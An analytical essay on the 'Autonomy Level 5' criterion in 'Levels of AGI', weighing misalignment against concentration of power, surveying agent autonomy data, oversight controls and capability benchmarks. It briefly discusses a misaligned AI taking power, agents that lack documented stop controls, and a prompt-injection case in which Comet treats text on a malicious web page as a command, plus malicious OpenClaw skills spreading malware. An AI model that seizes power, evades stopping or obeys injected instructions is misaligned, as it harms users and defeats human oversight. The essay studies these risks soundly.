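This is not a strict dilemma, because it matters whom the AI is aligned with. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests count morally would not help one group subjugate the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees, and an intermediate degree might be enough to prevent an AI takeover but too little to make the system a dependable tool for conquest. It is also possible that a degree too low to prevent a takeover would be enough for conquest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that there is a trade-off in practice, because many current alignment techniques make a model follow anyone's instructions more faithfully. They recommend methods that limit what a model can do even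 if it is misaligned, better resistance to manipulation by users and, above all, good governance.

Morris and colleagues don't specify whom an AI at Autonomy Level 5 must be aligned with. If it must be aligned with its operator, then an agent that fully meets their condition removes the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of concentration of power. It would serve a dictator as well as any other operator, and consulting humans at the right moments would mean consulting the dictator. If it must be aligned with society at large, it would sometimes have to refuse its operator, and someone would have to decide when.

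The two risks can also compound. A person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with a great deal and remove the people who might have kept it in check. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, it is then far better placed to take power for itself.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they considered how the benefits and risks change as a user gives up control. They found that risks to people rise with autonomy. For example, an agent allowed to spend from a bank account could empty it. Steps that each look safe can also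 combine to cause harm.

Their historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer semi-autonomous systems, which people still partly control. This seems to conflict with their own analysis, in which some benefits, including usefulness to the user, also grow with autonomy. They could reply that semi-autonomous systems already provide most of those benefits. They weigh arguments and don't measure how often harm occurs, so their study can't show how large the remaining benefit of full autonomy would be.

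They also use "fully autonomous" differently, to describe a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The sales manager's assistant might book trips for years at Autonomy Level 5 without writing any code. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs could be fully autonomous on their scale but still fall below Autonomy Level 5 because a programmer reviews all its work.

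In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous AI differently, as one that develops its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. They reject the idea that their position should expire once the technology improves. But because their definition includes the absence of responsible oversight, it makes full autonomy look unacceptable from the start, much as the definition of Autonomy Level 5 makes full autonomy look safe.

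Morris and colleagues don't propose a ban at any capability level. Choosing the autonomy level case by case, as they suggest, could work reasonably well for misalignment when the people choosing would also bear the harm and can return to closer supervision. For example, a company can let an agent reorder stationery unsupervised and keep a person in charge of payroll. Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument where one error could be catastrophic, as with missile warnings.

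Choosing the autonomy level case by case does much less to prevent concentration of power. A company deciding whether to automate one department has no reason to consider how that affects the distribution of power across society. A ruler who wants to escape the limits that officials impose would prefer an agent that needs no officials. Preventing concentration of power would require rules that bind the people who control the AI, whichever autonomy level they would have chosen.

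## Do the AI agents of 2026 meet the definition of Level 5?

An agent at Autonomy Level 5 has to work without continuous human oversight, know when to consult humans and act in an aligned fashion. The paper's table also predicts that this level of autonomy will succeed only with Exceptional AGI or ASI, so capability is a fourth criterion. Some products already run without anyone watching. Nobody has shown that any of them meets the other three criteria, and METR found even Anthropic's detailed evidence on alignment too weak to justify confidence.

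### How capable are the models?

In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the best chatbots as Emerging AGI, three levels below Exceptional. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that the 2025 revision keeps that rating and lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved. Neither the paper's authors nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a rating of the 2026 models.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Morris, Dafoe and Legg of "Levels of AGI" helped write, proposes a way to measure progress. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give a system and a group of people the same unpublished tasks for each faculty, then calculate what share of the people the system beats. The paper illustrates this only with hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient,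 with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. "Levels of AGI" expects an agent to need metacognition and social skills most. Google DeepMind has launched a contest to build better benchmarks (Burnell and Kelly, 2026).

Even a perfect score under this plan would not make a system an Exceptional AGI. Burnell and colleagues compare the system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, while "Levels of AGI" compares it with people who have the skill in question. An AI could read contracts better than 99% of the adults in that sample and still be worse at it than most lawyers.

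Others have announced AGI by their own definitions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that claim by the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and notes that nobody can agree on what it means. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, uses "competent" for an AI that works in one domain under close supervision. This is a much lower standard than Competent AGI, and the close supervision alone would rule out Autonomy Level 5.

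The best results of 2026 are far above what the chatbots of 2023 could achieve. ARC-AGI-3 belongs to a series of tests that people find easy and AI had long struggled with. According to Forrester, it went from unsolvable to solved in six months.

Agents have done less well on open-ended work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks. It lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

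Strong or weak results on particular tasks don't settle the capability level, because the thresholds apply to most tasks. Suppose a system beat every human at 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and 60% of skilled adults at the other 70. It would be a Competent AGI, and further progress on the 30 would not change that. "Levels of AGI" gives no exact figure for "most" but guesses that the share will be very high, though below 100%.

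*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of uneven skills, in which a model's score is the number of standard deviations above or below the human average.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
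| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, the newer model is at about the 99th percentile in mathematics (roughly Exceptional) and the 68th in visual reasoning (roughly Competent). Mathematics was one of the weaknesses that kept the 2023 chatbots at Emerging, so newer models probably rate higher. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, and it fell because the weaker skill improved more. A low index doesn't mean that a model is capable, since a model equally bad at every task would score 0.

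*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this unevenness to progress concentrating where training data and evaluation metrics are rich. Mathematics fits this explanation well because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, whereas no such check exists for whether an assistant was right to interrupt someone during dinner.

Peak performance also matters less for an agent than for a research tool. Coey's *On Jaggedness* observes that a single correct proof resolves a research problem, however many attempts failed before it. Worst-case performance matters more when an AI works across a wide domain and a mistake can do irreversible harm, as with an assistant that has access to someone's inbox and bank card.

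My hundred-task benchmark is hypothetical, and someone would have to choose the tasks for a real one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that benchmark selection and certification under "Levels of AGI" remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. It is reasonable to think that the best models have passed Emerging AGI, but there is no good evidence that any has reached Exceptional AGI.

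### Do agents already work without oversight?

Many AI agents of 2026 do meet the definition, at least for single tasks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. It uses the rival autonomy scale, which Feng also led the work on. At Level 5 of that scale, the user can only watch the agent and switch it off.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Usual level on Feng's scale | How it works |
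|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | Carries out a set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Completes a task with little chance for the user to step in |
| Business agents, once deployed | 13 | 3 to 5 | Starts by itself when something happens, such as a new email arriving |

One product can span several levels. An ordinary chat is at Level 1 on Feng's scale, while the "deep research" mode of the same assistant can be anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5.

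The researchers worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. They included only products that reached at least Level 2 on Feng's scale, so the index can't show how common high autonomy is among all AI products.

An agent can rate high on Feng's scale without reaching Autonomy Level 5. The index puts Perplexity's browser agent Comet at Levels 4 to 5 on Feng's scale, and Comet works on its own once a user has given it a task. But because it needs a user to give it the task, it is only a consultant (Autonomy Level 2) on Google DeepMind's scale, no matter how little anyone can steer it afterwards. A business agent that starts work whenever an email arrives comes closer to Level 5, although its owner has usually decided in advance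 which events it responds to and what it may do.

Coding agents are moving in the same direction. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes set-ups in which one agent continuously assigns work to other agents from a backlog or schedule, and a person steps in only when something fails. This is close to working without oversight, although it still depends on someone noticing the failures.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four products that act autonomously, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, though the controls may exist without being publicly documented. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once, so stopping a faulty agent also stops the ones that work.

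Developers publish little that would justify letting these agents run unsupervised. The index has eight safety entries for each of 30 products, and 135 of the 240 entries are empty because the information isn't public. The developers of 25 products disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 products no information is available about outside testing. Only four products have a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The difference matters because the same model can behave differently once it has tools, a memory and permission to act.

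Nearly all the products run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A fault in one model family could therefore affect many agents that look unrelated, and these three companies set the terms on which most of the others can operate. This dependence is relevant to concentration of power, the second risk that "Levels of AGI" lists for Level 5, and it has arisen well before anyone has established that any agent has reached that level.

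### Why do researchers disagree about full autonomy?

*Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent, says that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation". This seems to contradict the index, which puts several products at the top of an autonomy scale. But the survey did not examine products, and it cites a 2025 paper for the claim. A note to its table of Google DeepMind's levels says only that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

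Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. The survey presents four autonomy scales, including one from the OECD, and the answer for Comet depends on which scale we use.

| Scale | What the top level requires | Does Comet qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | No, it can do only some tasks |
| Feng and colleagues | Makes all decisions itself while the user watches | Sometimes, according to the index |
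| OECD | Acts entirely on its own, without human involvement | Arguably, once it has a task |
| "Levels of AGI" | Acts in an aligned fashion without continuous oversight, and knows when to consult humans | Not on the available evidence |

Feng's scale describes what the user can do, so a developer can produce a Level 5 agent just by removing the user's controls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how much the agent can do alone, which is harder for a developer to change. "Levels of AGI" also covers whether the agent behaves well when left alone. By that standard, Lassiter and Bent are right, as far as anyone can tell, though people already leave agents unsupervised, as the index reports.

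### Do agents know when to consult humans?

The best data on this come from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message, and the researchers could see the calls in this sample only one at a time.

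The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so the researchers think existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Users may also have been attempting harder tasks or learning to trust the tool.

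Experienced users supervised differently from beginners:

- People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
- People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

The two trends are consistent if people stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble, which is still oversight, but of a different kind. Claude Code's settings may explain part of the pattern, because it asks for approval by default and new users may not have changed this yet.

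Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is the study's most encouraging evidence for Autonomy Level 5, since an agent that consults humans at the right times should ask more when the work is harder. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

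But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. To judge its timing, researchers would need to know how often Claude failed to ask a question the user would have wanted. The sales manager's assistant, for example, could ask ten sensible questions about hotels and still fail by not mentioning her daughter's graduation. In 32% of interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct something, and in at least some of those cases Claude should probably have asked first.

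Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

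The study covers one company's models, and almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch than in law or medicine. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. It is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through technical work, so it adds more evidence about users' skill than about Claude's judgement of when to ask.

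### What about personal assistants?

The paper's only example of Autonomy Level 5, the autonomous personal assistant, was still marked "not yet unlocked" in September 2025. A few months later, an open-source agent called OpenClaw became famous. Staufer and colleagues write that OpenClaw and Moltbook arguably brought more attention to agents, and more concern about them, than ever before. On 2 February 2026, CNBC described OpenClaw as "generating buzz and fear globally". Six days later, The Decoder reported that malicious add-ons for the agent, called skills, were delivering malware through it.

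AI agents already do some of an assistant's work with little human direction. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10. Agents that monitored email and flagged urgent business messages scored 7.5, and those that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6. Agents that made restaurant reservations scored only 3 to 4 because they mostly followed explicit instructions. The scores are rough, and Anthropic often can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Still, the scores suggest that people first hand over chores in which a mistake does little harm.

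An assistant that reads messages from strangers may also follow instructions contained in them. Security researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. If the sales manager's assistant were about to forward her contracts to an unknown address, she might notice beforehand at Autonomy Level 4, but at Autonomy Level 5 she would find out only afterwards, if at all.

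People have also tried giving AI whole businesses to run. 80,000 Hours describes a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. It counts these among the best available attempts to measure how well models do messy work.

Even if assistants like these came into wide use before Exceptional AGI, that alone would not show that the paper's prediction was wrong, because "unlocking" refers to successful deployment as well as adoption. If most users read each email before the assistant sends it, the assistant is working below Autonomy Level 5. If they let it send everything and many of them lose money or leak private files, people have adopted it but its deployment has not succeeded. OpenClaw's early months look more like the second case than a success, although a few alarming reports are not enough to tell how most users fared.

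The evidence would be much stronger if millions of people left their correspondence, travel and payments to an assistant for a year and few regretted it. If the model behind the assistant were only an Expert AGI, the blank "possible" entry for Autonomy Level 5 in "Levels of AGI" would be wrong. The "likely" entry could still be right, since it concerns what happens once Exceptional AGI exists.

Morris and her co-authors could reply that an assistant that only managed calendars might well succeed early, because a general system's skills are uneven. This reply is less convincing for an assistant that ran most of someone's affairs, as their own example suggests. They could also reply that the model had become an Exceptional AGI by then, which would be hard to disprove without an agreed benchmark.
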